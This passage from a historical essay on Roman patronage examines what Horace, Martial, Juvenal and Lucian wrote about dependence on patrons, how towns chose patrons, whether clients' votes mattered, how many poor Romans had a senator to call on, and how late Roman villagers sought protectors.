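Editors also shaped what survives. In July 44 BC Cicero told Atticus that he would have to look through and correct his own letters before they were published, and that Tiro had about seventy of them. Cicero died the next year, and Tiro probably compiled the collection of letters to friends, including the book addressed to Tiro himself. Pliny chose his own letters for publication and says in the first that he collected those he had written with some care. Neither Cicero nor Pliny had much reason to include a letter in which he let down a dependant.

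The weaker party's side of the correspondence is mostly missing. None of Tiro's replies survive, nor do any letters from Trebatius, Firmus or Lupus. Matius is an exception, but he was rich and had powerful friends. At least one of Trebatius's letters was destroyed at his own request. In the spring of 53 BC Cicero wrote to him that he had torn it up as instructed, though all of it could have been read out at a public meeting.

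## Poems and satires written by dependants

Cicero and Pliny preserved almost nothing that their dependants wrote to them, but some dependants published poems about their position. Horace (65–8 BC) was a friend of Maecenas, a rich knight who advised the future emperor Augustus. Martial, from Bilbilis in Spain, lived in Rome from about AD 64 to 98 and wrote epigrams, short poems that often end in a joke. Juvenal wrote satires early in the second century. A few decades later, Lucian, a Syrian who wrote in Greek, described the lives of scholars who took paid posts in great houses. All four wanted to entertain their readers, and Horace and Martial also wrote for the men whose favour they needed.

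### Horace's introduction to Maecenas

Horace's father was a freedman who collected payments at auctions. Horace fought under Brutus at Philippi in 42 BC, on the losing side. According to Suetonius's *Life of Horace* (Loeb translation, 1914), he was then pardoned and bought a post as a treasury clerk, so he had an income before he found a patron.

In satire 1.6, Horace (*The Satires*, translated by A. S. Kline, 2005) reminds Maecenas how they met. Virgil and then Varius, another poet, had spoken for him. When Horace met Maecenas, he stammered a few words and said he had no famous father or country estate. Maecenas said little. Nine months later he called Horace back and asked him to be one of his friends.

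Horace treats the nine-month wait as proof that Maecenas chose his friends carefully and judged them by character, not birth. He had reasons to say so, since he was addressing Maecenas and answering people who sneered at a freedman's son for having such a friend. The wait also shows that Maecenas controlled the friendship, because Horace could do nothing to shorten it.

Konstan thinks the tie between Horace and Maecenas soon became a real friendship, though he reports a suggestion that Maecenas only added Horace's name to a list of welcome visitors, and that joining his circle had no more to do with affection than joining a club. Konstan cites the journey to Brundisium in satire 1.5, where Horace says nothing compares with the pleasure of friendship. But Horace says this about meeting Virgil, Varius and Plotius on the road, and some critics find him more formal about the politicians in the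 party. Suetonius gives better evidence of Maecenas's feelings. In his will, Maecenas asked Augustus to "be as mindful of Horatius Flaccus as of myself", when Horace could no longer do anything for him in return.

Much of satire 1.6 is about the advantages of not being a senator. Horace can ride to Tarentum on a mule, stroll round the Forum asking the price of cabbage, and lie in bed until ten, so he seems to have escaped the morning call, at least on some days. A few years later, in satire 2.6, he describes pushing through crowds to reach Maecenas's house. He says that in seven or eight years Maecenas had talked to him mostly about the time, the gladiators and the weather. Yet everyone assumed he knew state secrets and pestered him for favours.

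### The offer to return every gift

By about 20 BC, when Horace published the book containing epistle 1.7, he owned an estate in the Sabine hills that historians generally regard as a gift from Maecenas. In the epistle (*The Epistles*, Kline's translation, 2005), he explains to Maecenas why he has not come back to Rome. He had promised to be away for a week but has been gone all of August, and he now plans to spend the winter by the sea and return with the first swallow. If Maecenas wants him always at his side, he says, Maecenas must give him back his strong lungs and black curls.

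Horace tells a fable about a thin fox that squeezed into a corn bin, ate until its belly swelled and could not get out. A weasel told it that it would have to be as thin to leave as it had been to enter. If anyone applies the story to him, Horace will give up everything he has, because he would not exchange his freedom and peace for the wealth of Arabia. He reminds Maecenas that he calls him "king" and "father" to his face and speaks no less warmly behind his back. He also invites Maecenas to test whether Horace could return the gifts cheerfully.

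Maecenas could hardly have forced Horace to return a completed gift, so Horace would lose the estate only if he chose to honour his offer to give it back. Publishing the offer was still bold, because he was telling every reader that he would rather lose the estate than come when Maecenas called.

The rest of the poem is about Volteius Mena, an auctioneer of modest means. Philippus, a famous lawyer, notices him cleaning his nails in a barber's booth and invites him to dinner. Mena refuses. Next morning Philippus finds him selling cheap goods and greets him first, and Mena apologises for not having called on him. He accepts a second invitation, and soon he is calling on Philippus at dawn and dining with him regularly. Philippus takes him to the country, enjoys watching him marvel at the soil and the sky, and decides to have some fun. He gives him 7,000 sesterces, offers to lend him another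 7,000 and persuades him to buy a small farm. Thieves take the sheep, disease kills the goats, the crops fail and the ox dies at the plough. Mena rides to Philippus's house in the middle of the night and begs for his old life back.

In Horace's Epistles 1.7, Philippus amuses himself by giving Volteius Mena 7,000 sesterces and offering to lend him 7,000 more. The total was about fifteen years' pay for a soldier. Horace does not say whether Philippus helped Mena out of the debt.

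*Friends by Force*, a paper for an American classical association, reads the poem as an ironic comment on a friendship that Horace could not refuse, and points out that Mena resembles both Horace and his father. The resemblance is probably deliberate, since Horace's father also worked at auctions. But Philippus is a weak parallel for Maecenas. Philippus pursued a man who had turned him down, whereas Horace's friends recommended him to Maecenas, who took nine months to reply. Horace also says that Maecenas, unlike a host who presses unwanted pears on his guests, gave him things worth having.

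### Advice to a young man with a powerful friend

In epistle 1.18 Horace advises Lollius, a young man who has fought in Spain and now has a great man to please. Lollius is so frank that he would hate to look like a sponger. Horace says a friend differs from a sponger as a wife differs from a prostitute, but he also warns against the opposite fault, rudeness. The sponger watches for the rich man's nod and repeats his words. The rude man argues furiously about which road to take to Brundisium, and thinks his rudeness makes him honest.

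Most of the advice is about giving way. Lollius should keep his patron's secrets, even when drunk or angry. He should not praise his own tastes, and when the patron wants to hunt, he should put his poetry away and go along. He should not fall for a slave in the great man's house, because the owner may give him the slave and think that generous. He should think hard before recommending anyone, since he will be ashamed if the man turns out badly. He should also stay cheerful, because people take a quiet guest for a secretive one.

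Horace tells Lollius to yield to a powerful friend's "gentle commands", without telling him to agree with everything his patron says. He then writes that people who have courted such a friend dread it, though it seems pleasant to those who have not. He himself asks only for books, enough food for the year and the chance to live for himself. In his epistle to Scaeva, another young man with grand acquaintances, he advises anyone who loves peace and sleeping until daybreak to live in a quiet country town.

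### Augustus's offer

Augustus once wrote to Maecenas that he was overworked and ill and wanted Horace to help him write his letters. He joked that Horace would move from Maecenas's "parasitic table" to his own. The post would have brought Horace close to Augustus but taken up his time. Peter Jones, writing in the *Spectator*, illustrates the workload with Seneca's later description of an imperial secretary, who had to hear thousands of people and sort petitions before they reached the emperor.

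Horace declined Augustus's offer of a post as his secretary. Suetonius says that Augustus showed no resentment, and quotes his letters as evidence. In one, Augustus tells Horace to treat the palace as his home, since that was the relationship he had wanted "if your health had permitted", so Horace had evidently pleaded illness. In another, he says that even if Horace is too proud for his friendship, he will not be proud in return. Suetonius is a good witness because he later served the emperor Hadrian as secretary and could read such letters. The surviving text of his *Life* of Horace is probably a summary of a longer one, according to *Life, Poetic Career, Self-Presentation* (2014), a chapter on Horace.

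Horace had less control over what he wrote than over how he spent his days, because Augustus did not accept every refusal. Augustus commissioned a hymn from him for a state festival, and made him write a fourth book of odes by asking him to celebrate the victories of the emperor's stepsons, Tiberius and Drusus. When Augustus found that Horace's conversational poems left him out, he asked whether Horace was afraid that posterity would think less of him for having been the emperor's friend. Horace then wrote him an epistle.

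Horace also gained influence. In a letter introducing Septimius to Tiberius, he explains that Septimius begged for the recommendation because he believed Tiberius thought highly of Horace. Horace had considered refusing, but was afraid people would think he was hiding his influence to keep it for himself.

### Martial's complaints

Martial wrote more often than any other Roman poet about calling on rich men. In epigram 3.36 he complains that his patron Fabianus expects the same services from him as from a new friend. He has to call at dawn, follow Fabianus's chair through the mud, and go with him late in the day to the baths of Agrippa, though he bathes elsewhere. He asks whether he must always be a recruit, even after thirty Decembers. His toga is worn out and his own, and he asks for the wooden sword that a gladiator received on his discharge. Horace had used the same image to tell Maecenas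 that he had earned his discharge from writing verse, but by then he was already living on his farm.

In epigram 2.55 Martial tells a patron named Sextus that he had wanted to love him, but will pay court to him without loving him, since courtship is what Sextus wants. Konstan sees the epigram as an attack on the hypocrisy of great men who call someone a friend and treat him as a client. In epigram 3.46 Martial proposes sending his freedman to attend a patron in his place, since the freedman can perform all of a client's duties and Martial can then do what only a friend can.

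Martial tells one host that the man who eats at his table loves the boar, the mullet and the oysters, not the host, and would become Martial's friend if Martial dined that well. In *Epigrams. Book 4*, Martial lists the jobs open to an honest poor man thinking of moving to Rome, including pimp, parasite and seller of false promises of influence at the palace, and asks how he will live if he can do none of them.

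### What the sportula was worth

In epigram 4.68 Martial complains that Sextus invites him to a dinner worth a hundred *quadrantes* while dining well himself, and asks whether he has been invited to eat or to envy. A hundred *quadrantes* was also the usual sum for the *sportula*. Parker, in *Patronage of Letters in the Early Roman Empire*, converts it to 25 *asses*, or 6.25 sesterces. Prices and wages from Pompeii, Tacitus and the poets give an idea of what that sum was worth.

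| Price or wage | Amount | What one *sportula* covered |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the baths for a man | 1 *quadrans* | 100 visits |
| Ordinary wine in a Pompeian tavern | 1 *as* a drink | 25 drinks |
| Wheat in Rome after Nero cut the price in AD 64 | 3 sesterces for about 6.7 kg | about 14 kg |
| A legionary's pay before Domitian raised it | 10 *asses* a day | 2.5 days |
| A legionary's pay after the rise | about 13 *asses* a day | just under 2 days |
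| Horace's local school in the 50s BC | 8 coins, probably *asses*, a month | about 3 months |

For a poor man, two days' pay for a morning's attendance was worth having. Collecting it every day would have made him about 2,280 sesterces a year, almost twice a soldier's pay after the rise, but probably few callers managed this. In epigram 4.26 Martial calculates that he lost about 60 sesterces, or roughly ten payments, by not calling on a man named Postumus for a whole year. He adds that a cheap toga costs more than that, and callers had to wear a toga.

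The *sportula* meant far less to a knight. A knight's fortune of 400,000 sesterces, invested at five or six per cent, brought in 20,000 to 24,000 a year, equal to nine or ten *sportulae* every day. Martial once asked a man named Caecilianus to lend him 100,000 sesterces towards a farm, the equivalent of 16,000 *sportulae*. Martial cannot have been calling on rich men mainly for the handout. Others in the queue were richer still, if we can believe Juvenal's first satire, where magistrates collect the money and one man claims a share for his wife by pointing to her closed and empty litter. Behind them stand dependants who need the money for clothes, shoes, bread and firewood.

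### Why Horace did better than Martial

White and Saller disagree about whether a poet of Martial's rank needed a patron's money. White argues that a knight's fortune gave a modestly comfortable living, so Martial wanted help to live better rather than to survive. Saller replies that the requirement of 400,000 sesterces dated from the Republic and no longer bought a decent life in a city as expensive as Rome. Parker agrees with White because he finds no sign of serious inflation in the period, though Rome could still have been too expensive for a man on that income.

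Martial certainly received a good deal. The emperor Domitian gave him the legal privileges of a father of three children, which included the right to inherit from friends, and he owned a small farm at Nomentum, near Rome. When he went home to Spain, Pliny paid for his journey in return for their friendship and some verses. Saller points out that Martial's poem to Pliny does not mention money, so the lack of any mention of gifts in his other poems is little evidence that he received none.

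Horace's estate was large enough to live on, and he did not have to attend anyone to keep it. Martial had property too, but he asked many patrons for small things, and none of them had much reason to look after him. A poor man who relies on a dozen powerful friends can lose one without much harm, but he has to call on all of them.

Some poets' work was worth more to a patron than others'. White holds that a poet was a friend like other friends. A review of his later book *Promised Verse* in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* quotes Jasper Griffin's objection that an ordinary client could not offer a great man immortal glory. Augustus's complaint at being left out of Horace's poems supports Griffin, since the ruler of the empire was asking a freedman's son for a mention. Martial could also offer fame, and Pliny thanked him for it, but Pliny wrote light verse himself and knew other men who did.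 In *Epigrams Book III*, Martial tells his new book to find a protector quickly, before a cook uses it to wrap fish.

Horace could also leave Rome, since he wrote as well in the country, and perhaps better. Martial wrote about Roman society and needed its dinner parties for material. After 34 years he moved to Spain, where a woman named Marcella gave him a house and land. He now had an estate, as Horace did, but he wrote little for three years. In the preface to the book he finally sent to Rome, Martial (*Epigrams. Book 12*) says that he misses his old audience and feels like an advocate pleading in a strange court.

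Horace's success depended largely on having a good patron. Ovid, the most popular poet of the next generation, had family property, the rank of knight and a talent that was his own. Augustus still exiled him to the Black Sea in AD 8, partly because of his love poetry, and years of pleading letters to influential friends did not bring him home. Martial spent his best years under Domitian, whom he called "prince of princes". After Domitian's murder, when it was safe to criticise him, Martial praised Terentius Priscus, his last important patron, for daring to be good "under a harsh ruler".

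### Two dinners at one table

For a while Domitian had patrons give proper dinners instead of money (the *sportula*), and Martial began to complain about the dinners. In epigram 3.60 he asks a host named Ponticus why the two of them eat different food, and suggests that they share the same menu, since he no longer gets the *sportula*. White quotes epigram 9.2, in which a man serves his friend black bread and rough Corsican wine but gives his mistress fine wheat cakes and good Setian wine.

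Juvenal's fifth satire describes a dinner at which the host, Virro, serves his client Trebius worse food and wine than his own. Trebius has heard nothing from Virro for two months and is invited because there is an empty place on the lowest couch. Virro drinks old wine from a jewelled cup. Trebius gets wine too rough for cleaning wool, in a cracked glass or in a good cup with a guard to count the gems. His bread is mouldy, and a slave stops him when he reaches for the soft white loaf. Virro eats lobster with asparagus, while Trebius has a crab with half an egg. Virro's fish comes from Corsica or Sicily, and Trebius's comes from the Tiber, where it has grown fat on sewage.

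Juvenal says that Virro wants to hurt Trebius, not just save money, because he finds no comedy funnier than a hungry man in tears. If someone gave Trebius 400,000 sesterces, Virro would call him brother and press the best dishes on him, but Juvenal says he would be honouring the money. Juvenal asks only that Virro dine with his guests as a fellow citizen, not that he match the generous presents that Seneca and other rich men once sent to their humbler friends.

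Juvenal then turns on the guest, Trebius, saying that a man who will put up with all this deserves it and will soon be offering his shaved head to be slapped. The speaker of this poem is not a dependant, and he has less sympathy for Trebius than Martial has for himself. But hosts did serve their guests by rank. Pliny, a host himself, describes such a host in the letter where he explains his own rule of serving everyone the same.

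### Lucian on salaried posts

Lucian's essay, usually known by its Latin title *De mercede conductis* (*On Salaried Posts in Great Houses*), is about people whom rich households hired. White lists philosophers, schoolmasters, teachers of rhetoric and musicians among them. Lucian warns his friend Timocles, who is considering such a post, and follows a typical scholar from his first visit to his dismissal.

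The scholar gets up early, stands among the callers and tips the doorman. When the great man at last asks him a question, he is too nervous to answer. He passes the test, goes to his first dinner, does not know how to behave and annoys the older friends of the house. The next morning the host says that they will share everything and asks him to name his salary. He is too embarrassed, and an old friend of the host proposes a sum far below what he had hoped for.

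In Lucian's *On Salaried Posts in Great Houses*, a bell wakes the Greek scholar in a rich Roman's household before dawn. His employer has no interest in philosophy, but likes to be seen with a man in a long beard and a Greek cloak. At dinner the others drink the best old wine, while he drinks something cheap from a silver or gold cup so that nobody can see the colour. Lucian tells of Thesmopolis, a Stoic whose rich employer asked him to carry her pregnant lapdog on a journey. It licked his beard and had its puppies in his cloak. When the scholar is old, the household accuses him of some offence and puts him out, and nobody else will hire him.

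Unlike Horace and Martial, Lucian's scholar has an agreed wage, but in Lucian's account this makes his position worse. His employer pays in small instalments and treats him as a servant, but still calls him a friend. The scholar therefore knows what he is owed but cannot demand it without seeming rude.

Lucian admits that he has never held such a post and is repeating what others have told him. He later took a well-paid job in the Roman administration of Egypt and wrote an *Apology* for readers who remembered the essay, arguing that serving the emperor in public business was quite different from serving a rich man at home.

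### How far to trust the satirists

Martial arrived in Rome about AD 64 and published his third book around 87 or 88, so he could not have served Fabianus in Rome for thirty Decembers. Either he exaggerated or the speaker of the poem is not quite Martial. He was not a beggar, since he could send a freedman to stand in for him. Parker cites Alex Hardie's argument that Martial's beggar's manner had Greek models and was a "selective caricature" of his life.

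The poets were also selective about whom they called friends in their work. The reviewer of *Promised Verse* notes that they rarely include schoolteachers or Greek writers, even when other sources show that they knew some. Horace may have had particular reasons to present himself as the friend of gentlemen, because he was a freedman's son. His account of a sincere friendship with Maecenas therefore needs as much caution as Martial's complaints.

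Agreement between satirists is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Juvenal's third satire a poor man, Umbricius, leaves Rome because he cannot lie or flatter, which is very close to Martial's advice to the honest man. Both poets may have been describing something common, or Juvenal may have borrowed from Martial, whom he knew. Konstan quotes a later epigram, falsely ascribed to Seneca, whose speaker says that his great friend ruined him and his humble one deserted him. Such complaints had perhaps become a literary exercise by then.

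The evidence is better where a satirist and a patron describe the same thing from opposite sides, as Juvenal and Pliny do with unequal dinners, or where a poet mentions an ordinary detail to make a joke, as Martial does with the price of a toga. It is weakest on the people who lived on the *sportula*. Juvenal's hungry Trebius never speaks in the satire, and even if he had existed, he would have been well enough connected that Virro might invite him to dinner.

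## How many people patronage reached and what they gained

Martial, Juvenal and Lucian wrote about people who dined in rich men's houses, which most inhabitants of the empire never did. To find out whether patronage reached most people, historians have to use inscriptions, laws and, occasionally, rough calculations.

### Towns that chose a patron

Towns as well as individuals had patrons. A council that chose one often had the agreement engraved on a bronze tablet (*tabula patronatus*). In AD 6 the senate and people of Bocchorus, a small town on Majorca, chose Marcus Atilius Vernus as their patron, and he received them into his own and his family's *fides* and clientship. Gentlemen avoided the word "client", but towns used it freely, perhaps because no single person lost face by it.

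Some councils explained what they wanted. In AD 101 Ferentinum, south-east of Rome, sent envoys to Pomponius Bassus, who was running the emperor Trajan's scheme to support poor children in Italy. They asked him to accept the town as a client of his house and to let them put up the tablet there, where his callers would see it. In 242 Peltuinum, in central Italy, offered to make Nummia Varia, a priestess from a senatorial family, its patron. The councillors asked her to use the authority of her rank to protect them, individually and as a community. Women could not plead in court, so Peltuinum was hoping for her name and connections. Cirta, in North Africa, wanted advocates. Fronto, its most famous native, who taught the future emperor Marcus Aurelius, advised the council to choose three leading speakers in the Roman courts.

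Lawmakers worried that powerful men would pressure towns into choosing them as patrons. The charter of Urso, a colony in southern Spain that Caesar planned, allowed the council to choose a Roman senator as patron only if he was living in Italy as a private citizen without a command. Three-quarters of the councillors had to agree by ballot, and a magistrate who broke the rule owed 100,000 sesterces. Augustus later banned honours for governors during their term and for sixty days afterwards. Nicols, a historian of town patronage, argues that Augustus's rules also stopped most communities without Roman citizenship from choosing their governors as patrons.

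Nicols estimates, in a *Supplementary Note to Chapter 7*, that each senator was patron of about ten towns and each town had about fifteen senators as patrons. His evidence is a bronze list of the councillors and patrons of Canusium in southern Italy, dated 223. Only one other such list survives, from Timgad in North Africa. The Canusium list has 39 patrons, of whom he counts 27 as senators. If all of Italy's 400 or so towns had been like Canusium, each of the 600 senators would have had 18 towns. But Canusium had unusually many patrons, since six of them are also known from other inscriptions and few towns have that many patrons recorded in inscriptions. Nicols therefore scaled the other towns down in proportion.

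He calls these figures "highly speculative", and they are probably too high. Only 182 Italian towns have any recorded patron, and he assumes that the remaining 218 had as many patrons on average. If they had none, his method gives about five towns for each senator. The number of senatorial patrons in inscriptions falls from almost 50 a decade under Augustus to about 10 a decade around AD 200, and the historian Claude Eilers thinks this is because senators lost interest in the role.

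Even five towns would have been a lot for one man to look after. Nicols suggests that senators mostly lent their names, and so made the honour attractive to rich local men, who paid for buildings. Towns tended to choose senators early in their careers, before other towns could. Tifernum chose Pliny when he was little more than a boy, and he later built it a temple. Local patrons usually received the honour in middle age, after they had given something. A poor townsman might gain a temple or a bath house from this, but the council chose the patrons and he had no say.

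### Who rose in North Africa

Most of these inscriptions record honours for a whole community, so they show little about what any one client gained. To study individual gains, Saller (2009), in *Patronage and provincials*, examined all the inscriptions from North Africa rather than scattered examples from across the empire. He chose the region because its inscriptions are plentiful and because in the second century North Africans won more places in the imperial aristocracy than men from anywhere else outside Italy.

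Saller argued in his thesis, *Patronage and social mobility in the aristocracies of the Principate*, that historians had greatly overestimated how far officials by then rose through seniority and merit. Many posts and honours depended solely on patronage, which he called "perhaps the best explanation" for the growing number of provincials in the aristocracy. Rome had no examinations like those of imperial China and, as Saller (1982) points out in *Conclusion*, remarkably little formal machinery for finding administrators. The emperor appointed men he had heard of, and he could hear of a young man from Cirta through a returning governor or a senator from the same town.

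The best-documented case of this kind is that of Sennius Sollemnis, a Gallic notable from what is now Normandy who was a friend and client of at least two governors. *La aportacion de la epigrafia para el conocimiento de la amicitia-relacion* (Serrano Delgado 1987) cites the Thorigny Marble, a monument to him from 238. When other Gauls wanted to prosecute one of these governors, Claudius Paulinus, after his term, Sollemnis objected that his city had not instructed him to accuse anyone, and they dropped the case. Paulinus, by then governing in Britain, gave him a place on his staff, promised him a commission as a tribune and sent him its salary of 25,000 sesterces in gold, along with a sealskin and some expensive clothes. A second governor recommended Sollemnis to a colleague and told this story to explain why.

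Sollemnis gained because he had a voice in the council of the Gauls, whose accusations could end a governor's career. Few provincials had anything comparable to offer. *Empire of virtue* (Penders 2021), a study of how North Africans praised their rulers, finds that soldiers made most of the private dedications to governors and other high officials in the second and early third centuries. It finds few from civilians and links this to how hard it was for them to reach a governor. One exception is a lawyer at Cuicul who honoured the commander of the legion as his patron. Town councils most often praised an official for *innocentia*, "blamelessness", meaning above all that he had not abused his office.

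Serrano Delgado also collected inscriptions from lower down the social scale, in which unequal people call each other friends. In one from Tibur, near Rome, a clerk honours one of the emperor's financial agents. The villagers of Eburodunum, now Yverdon in Switzerland, thank a local magistrate as their "friend and patron". Cities and notables along the Spanish coast gave statues to Licinius Secundus, the freedman of one of Trajan's closest advisers, so freeborn men were courting a former slave. Roman jurists even discuss brokers who took a fee for arranging a post or a friendship.

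All this is good evidence that patrons helped people to rise, but it concerns people who already had money. Patronage mostly decided which of the men rich enough to be knights got a post. Patronage alone also cannot explain why Africans did better than Gauls, since every province had governors who could act as patrons. Africa's growing wealth must have mattered, and so did the Africans already in Rome, who could recommend others. The inscriptions also leave out clients who got nothing from their patrons. The number of inscriptions can mislead too. Hellström argues in *Epigraphy and Ambitions* that the number of building inscriptions around Carthage follows the prospects of ambitious local men more closely than the amount of building.

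### Clients' votes

Under the Republic, a poor man could offer a patron his vote. Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, the standard nineteenth-century account, described a "rabble of clients" who came to rival the independent citizens. He believed that in earlier times a client would not marry off his children without his patron's consent. In 1912 Matthias Gelzer argued that the nobles' power rested on personal ties of this kind, which ran through all of society. Many historians accepted his view and treated elections as contests between families with larger or smaller followings.

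Peter Brunt attacked this view in the 1980s. He pointed out that ancient writers hardly ever mention clients when they explain why a candidate won or a bill failed, and that a client with several patrons could not obey them all. Fergus Millar added that politicians spent a lot of time making speeches to crowds in the Forum, which would have been pointless if patrons had already settled the votes. Henrik Mouritsen agrees that clients did not decide the outcome, but he doubts that the crowds represented ordinary Romans, because most working people could not spare the day.

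The numbers support Mouritsen. Lily Ross Taylor estimated that the voting enclosure at Rome held up to 70,000 people, and others have proposed much lower figures. The census of 70 BC counted about 900,000 citizens, so at most about one in thirteen could have voted at a time. In elections for consul, citizens voted in 193 groups, which officials called in order of wealth until someone had a majority. Everyone without property belonged to a single group, so a noble who wanted to be consul had little to gain from the votes of his poorest clients. Their votes counted for more in elections for tribune, where wealth did not determine the groups.

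Voters had also stopped declaring their choice aloud. Between 139 and 107 BC, four laws introduced written ballots, first for elections, then for most trials, then legislation and finally treason trials. Marius narrowed the voting gangways in the same period. In Cicero's dialogue *De legibus* (*On the Laws*), his brother Quintus complains that the ballot destroyed the influence of the best men. Cicero proposes that the people keep the ballot as a guarantee of their freedom, but show it to any leading citizen who wants to see it. His proposal suggests that patrons could no longer find out how their clients voted.

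Candidates in Cicero's time relied heavily on bribery, and the senate repeatedly passed measures against it. In 54 BC Cicero told his brother that interest rates had risen from 4 to 8 per cent a year because candidates were borrowing so much. Two of them planned to spend 10 million sesterces on the group that would vote first. They would not have needed to spend so much if they had already controlled those votes. Bribery continued after the secret ballot was introduced, because a candidate's agents could hold the money back until they knew how a whole group had voted.

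The strongest evidence for patrons' influence on elections is a campaign handbook addressed to Cicero, supposedly by his brother Quintus. It recommends a large escort and a crowd of morning callers. But it also says that the humbler callers now visit several candidates, and that a candidate should give them special attention so that they come to prefer him. It tells him to win over the leaders of trade associations and neighbourhoods, who can bring their members with them. Patrons clearly influenced elections, but they had to compete for these voters, which gave ordinary clients some bargaining power for a few weeks each year, though none of them could prove that he had voted as promised.

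### How many of the poor could have had a senator

No ancient writer recorded how many of Rome's poor had a patron in the senate, but a rough calculation can set some limits. Rome was the first western city to reach a million inhabitants, according to Brewminate's *Poverty in the Ancient Roman World*, but many of them were slaves, foreigners, women and children. Augustus wrote that just over 200,000 people were receiving free grain in 2 BC. These were male citizens living in Rome, so their number is a rough estimate of the city's ordinary citizen men. If each of them had called every morning on one of the 600 senators, senators would have averaged about 333 callers a day.

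The estimates below all assume that all 600 senators were in Rome and receiving visitors. They differ in their assumptions about how many callers came to each house, how many of these were poor, and how often a poor man called at any house.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers per house each morning | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of callers who were poor | half | half | all |
| How often each poor man called | every morning | every second morning | every second morning |
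| Poor men with a senator to call on | 6,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Share of 200,000 | 3% | 15% | 60% |

The cost of handouts makes the high estimate very unlikely. A senator needed a fortune of at least a million sesterces, which brought in perhaps 50,000 to 60,000 a year. At the usual 6.25 sesterces a head, a daily handout for 100 callers would have cost him about 228,000 a year. Even 20 callers would have used up most of his income. Senators like Pliny, who had many millions, could afford many callers, but the poorer ones could not, unless most of their callers received nothing. Some senators were also away governing provinces or on their estates. The true share was therefore probably below the middle estimate, which would mean that at least five out of six poor citizens in Rome had no senator to call on. The proportion without one must have been far higher outside Rome.

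Lampe, in *Patrons and Clients*, takes almost the opposite view. He writes that the empire's inhabitants lived in vertical relationships of dependency, which shaped their identity much more than contact with their equals did. Both claims could be true, because most people depended on someone of lower rank than a senator. A freedman depended on his former owner, who might be a baker. A tenant depended on his landlord, and a shopkeeper might know a knight's steward. Some of these people could pass a request further up, but each person along the way had to think it worth passing on. Lampe's example of a dependant is a man who can name his senator, and on these figures such men were a small minority.

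### The power to refuse

Patronage helped few people but gave patrons much power. The historian Andrew Wallace-Hadrill explains this by saying that patrons controlled access to posts, loans and favourable judgements, of which there were never enough for everyone. In a passage that First Things quotes, he describes patronage as a network that had the effect of "mediating state resources through personal relationships". A patron could not satisfy everyone who asked, and did not need to. People kept asking because he might help them and they could not get what they wanted without him.

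After a serious illness, Pliny wrote to Trajan asking him to reward Harpocras, the Egyptian therapist who had treated him, with Roman citizenship. Trajan agreed. Pliny then learned that an Egyptian had to be a citizen of Alexandria first, and wrote again. Trajan replied that, like earlier emperors, he did not grant Alexandrian citizenship lightly, but he granted it this time. Harpocras gained both citizenships because one of his patients could write to the emperor. There must have been many other skilled therapists in Egypt, and a patient with Pliny's access was valuable as long as emperors granted citizenship sparingly.

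Wallace-Hadrill's argument also helps to explain why callers put up with so much. Maecenas and Caesar kept Horace and Trebatius waiting but never refused them. Someone with less talent or fewer friends might have waited indefinitely.

It is hard to test how often patrons refused, since people did not record refusals in inscriptions. A better test is what happened when the state gave something out by rule. From 123 BC a law of Gaius Gracchus let citizens at Rome buy grain every month at a fixed low price, and from 58 BC it was free. The ration was about 33 kilograms a month. At the price Nero set in AD 64 it was worth 15 sesterces, less than three payments of the *sportula*. But the poor got it every month without calling on anyone at dawn, and no single senator could withhold it. Cicero reports that the leading men opposed Gracchus's law because they thought it would drain the treasury and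 make the people idle.

Refusing someone gave a patron less leverage where several patrons competed. A caller snubbed by one candidate could go to another, as the handbook on campaigning warns Cicero. Under the emperors, people at the top of society lost much of this choice because every great favour came from one man. In the countryside, the late Roman state created a new demand for protection.

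### Villagers and their protectors

In the fourth century the emperors taxed land heavily and made town councillors collect the money. Small farmers looked for someone who could keep the collectors away, often an army officer or a former governor with influence over the courts.

Emperors tried to stop the patronage of villages, and their laws against it are in book 11, title 24 of the *Theodosian Code*, a collection that Theodosius II published in 438. In 360, after hearing that large numbers of Egyptian farmers had put themselves under the protection of powerful men, including generals, Constantius II ordered the protectors to pay whatever the farmers had avoided paying. A law of about 370 fined patrons 25 pounds of gold for each estate and threatened the farmers with punishment. In 399 the fine rose to 40 pounds, and soon afterwards a patron could lose all his property and the farmers their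 land. In 415 the government gave up prosecuting patrons who had acquired such land before 397, provided that they met the public charges on it.

The rising penalties suggest that the earlier laws had failed. The laws may make the practice look more common than it was, since an emperor often legislated in response to one official's letter about one province. But they are good evidence of motives, because no emperor would have threatened farmers with the loss of their land unless some of them were seeking out these patrons for their own benefit.

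Libanius, a teacher of rhetoric at Antioch in Syria, described what villagers gained from patronage in Oration 47, addressed to the emperor Theodosius I in about 390. He writes that large villages with many small owners gave the local commander wheat, barley or gold, and in return the soldiers quartered there protected them. The villagers took their neighbours' land and crops, and when councillors came to collect taxes, the villagers drove them off with stones. The councillors had to make up the shortfall, and some were ruined. Tenants also turned to commanders for protection. A group of Jewish families who had worked Libanius's own land for four generations wanted to decide for themselves how they worked. He took them to court, but they turned to the commander, whose influence won them the case.

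Libanius was an angry landlord, and his stories about stealing and stone-throwing may be unfair to the villagers, but he had no reason to invent his own defeat. These tenants could choose between two powerful men, and they took the one who asked for less. Patronage worked for them as the moralists said it should, except that they paid for it.

In the 440s Salvian, a priest at Marseille, described a much worse bargain in Gaul. He wrote in *De gubernatione Dei* (*On the Government of God*) that poor farmers who could not bear the taxes handed themselves over to powerful men for protection. He says they became *dediticii*, the word for people who had surrendered to Rome. Salvian would have praised the rich for defending the poor out of kindness, but they sold their protection for almost all the farmer's property. The father was safe for his lifetime, he says, but his sons inherited nothing.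 Some farmers still owed tax on land they had lost. When they could no longer bear it, they moved to a rich man's estate as tenants, and in time the owner treated them as slaves.

Salvian was preaching that the Romans deserved their defeats by the barbarians, so he had every reason to describe the worst cases as normal. On the loss of land, though, the law of 415 supports him, because its drafters took it for granted that patrons in Egypt now owned land they had gained through patronage. His farmers differed from Libanius's villagers mainly in what they could do if the patron's terms were bad. The Syrians acted as a village and could play a commander off against a landlord. Salvian's farmers came to a patron one family at a time, already in debt, and often had no one else who could protect them.

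## Advice on frankness and flattery, from Plutarch to Bacon

A patron had reason to distrust pleasant words from people whose requests he could refuse. Cicero warned that a cunning flatterer sometimes pretends to disagree, but he gave no way of recognising one. About 150 years later Plutarch, in *How One May Discern A Flatterer From A Friend*, offered a series of tests for doing so, followed by rules for telling a great man that he is wrong. Ancient writers treated such frank speech, *parrhesia* in Greek, as the mark of a friend. Scholars and courtiers were still using the essay in the sixteenth century, when kings faced much the same problem with their ministers.

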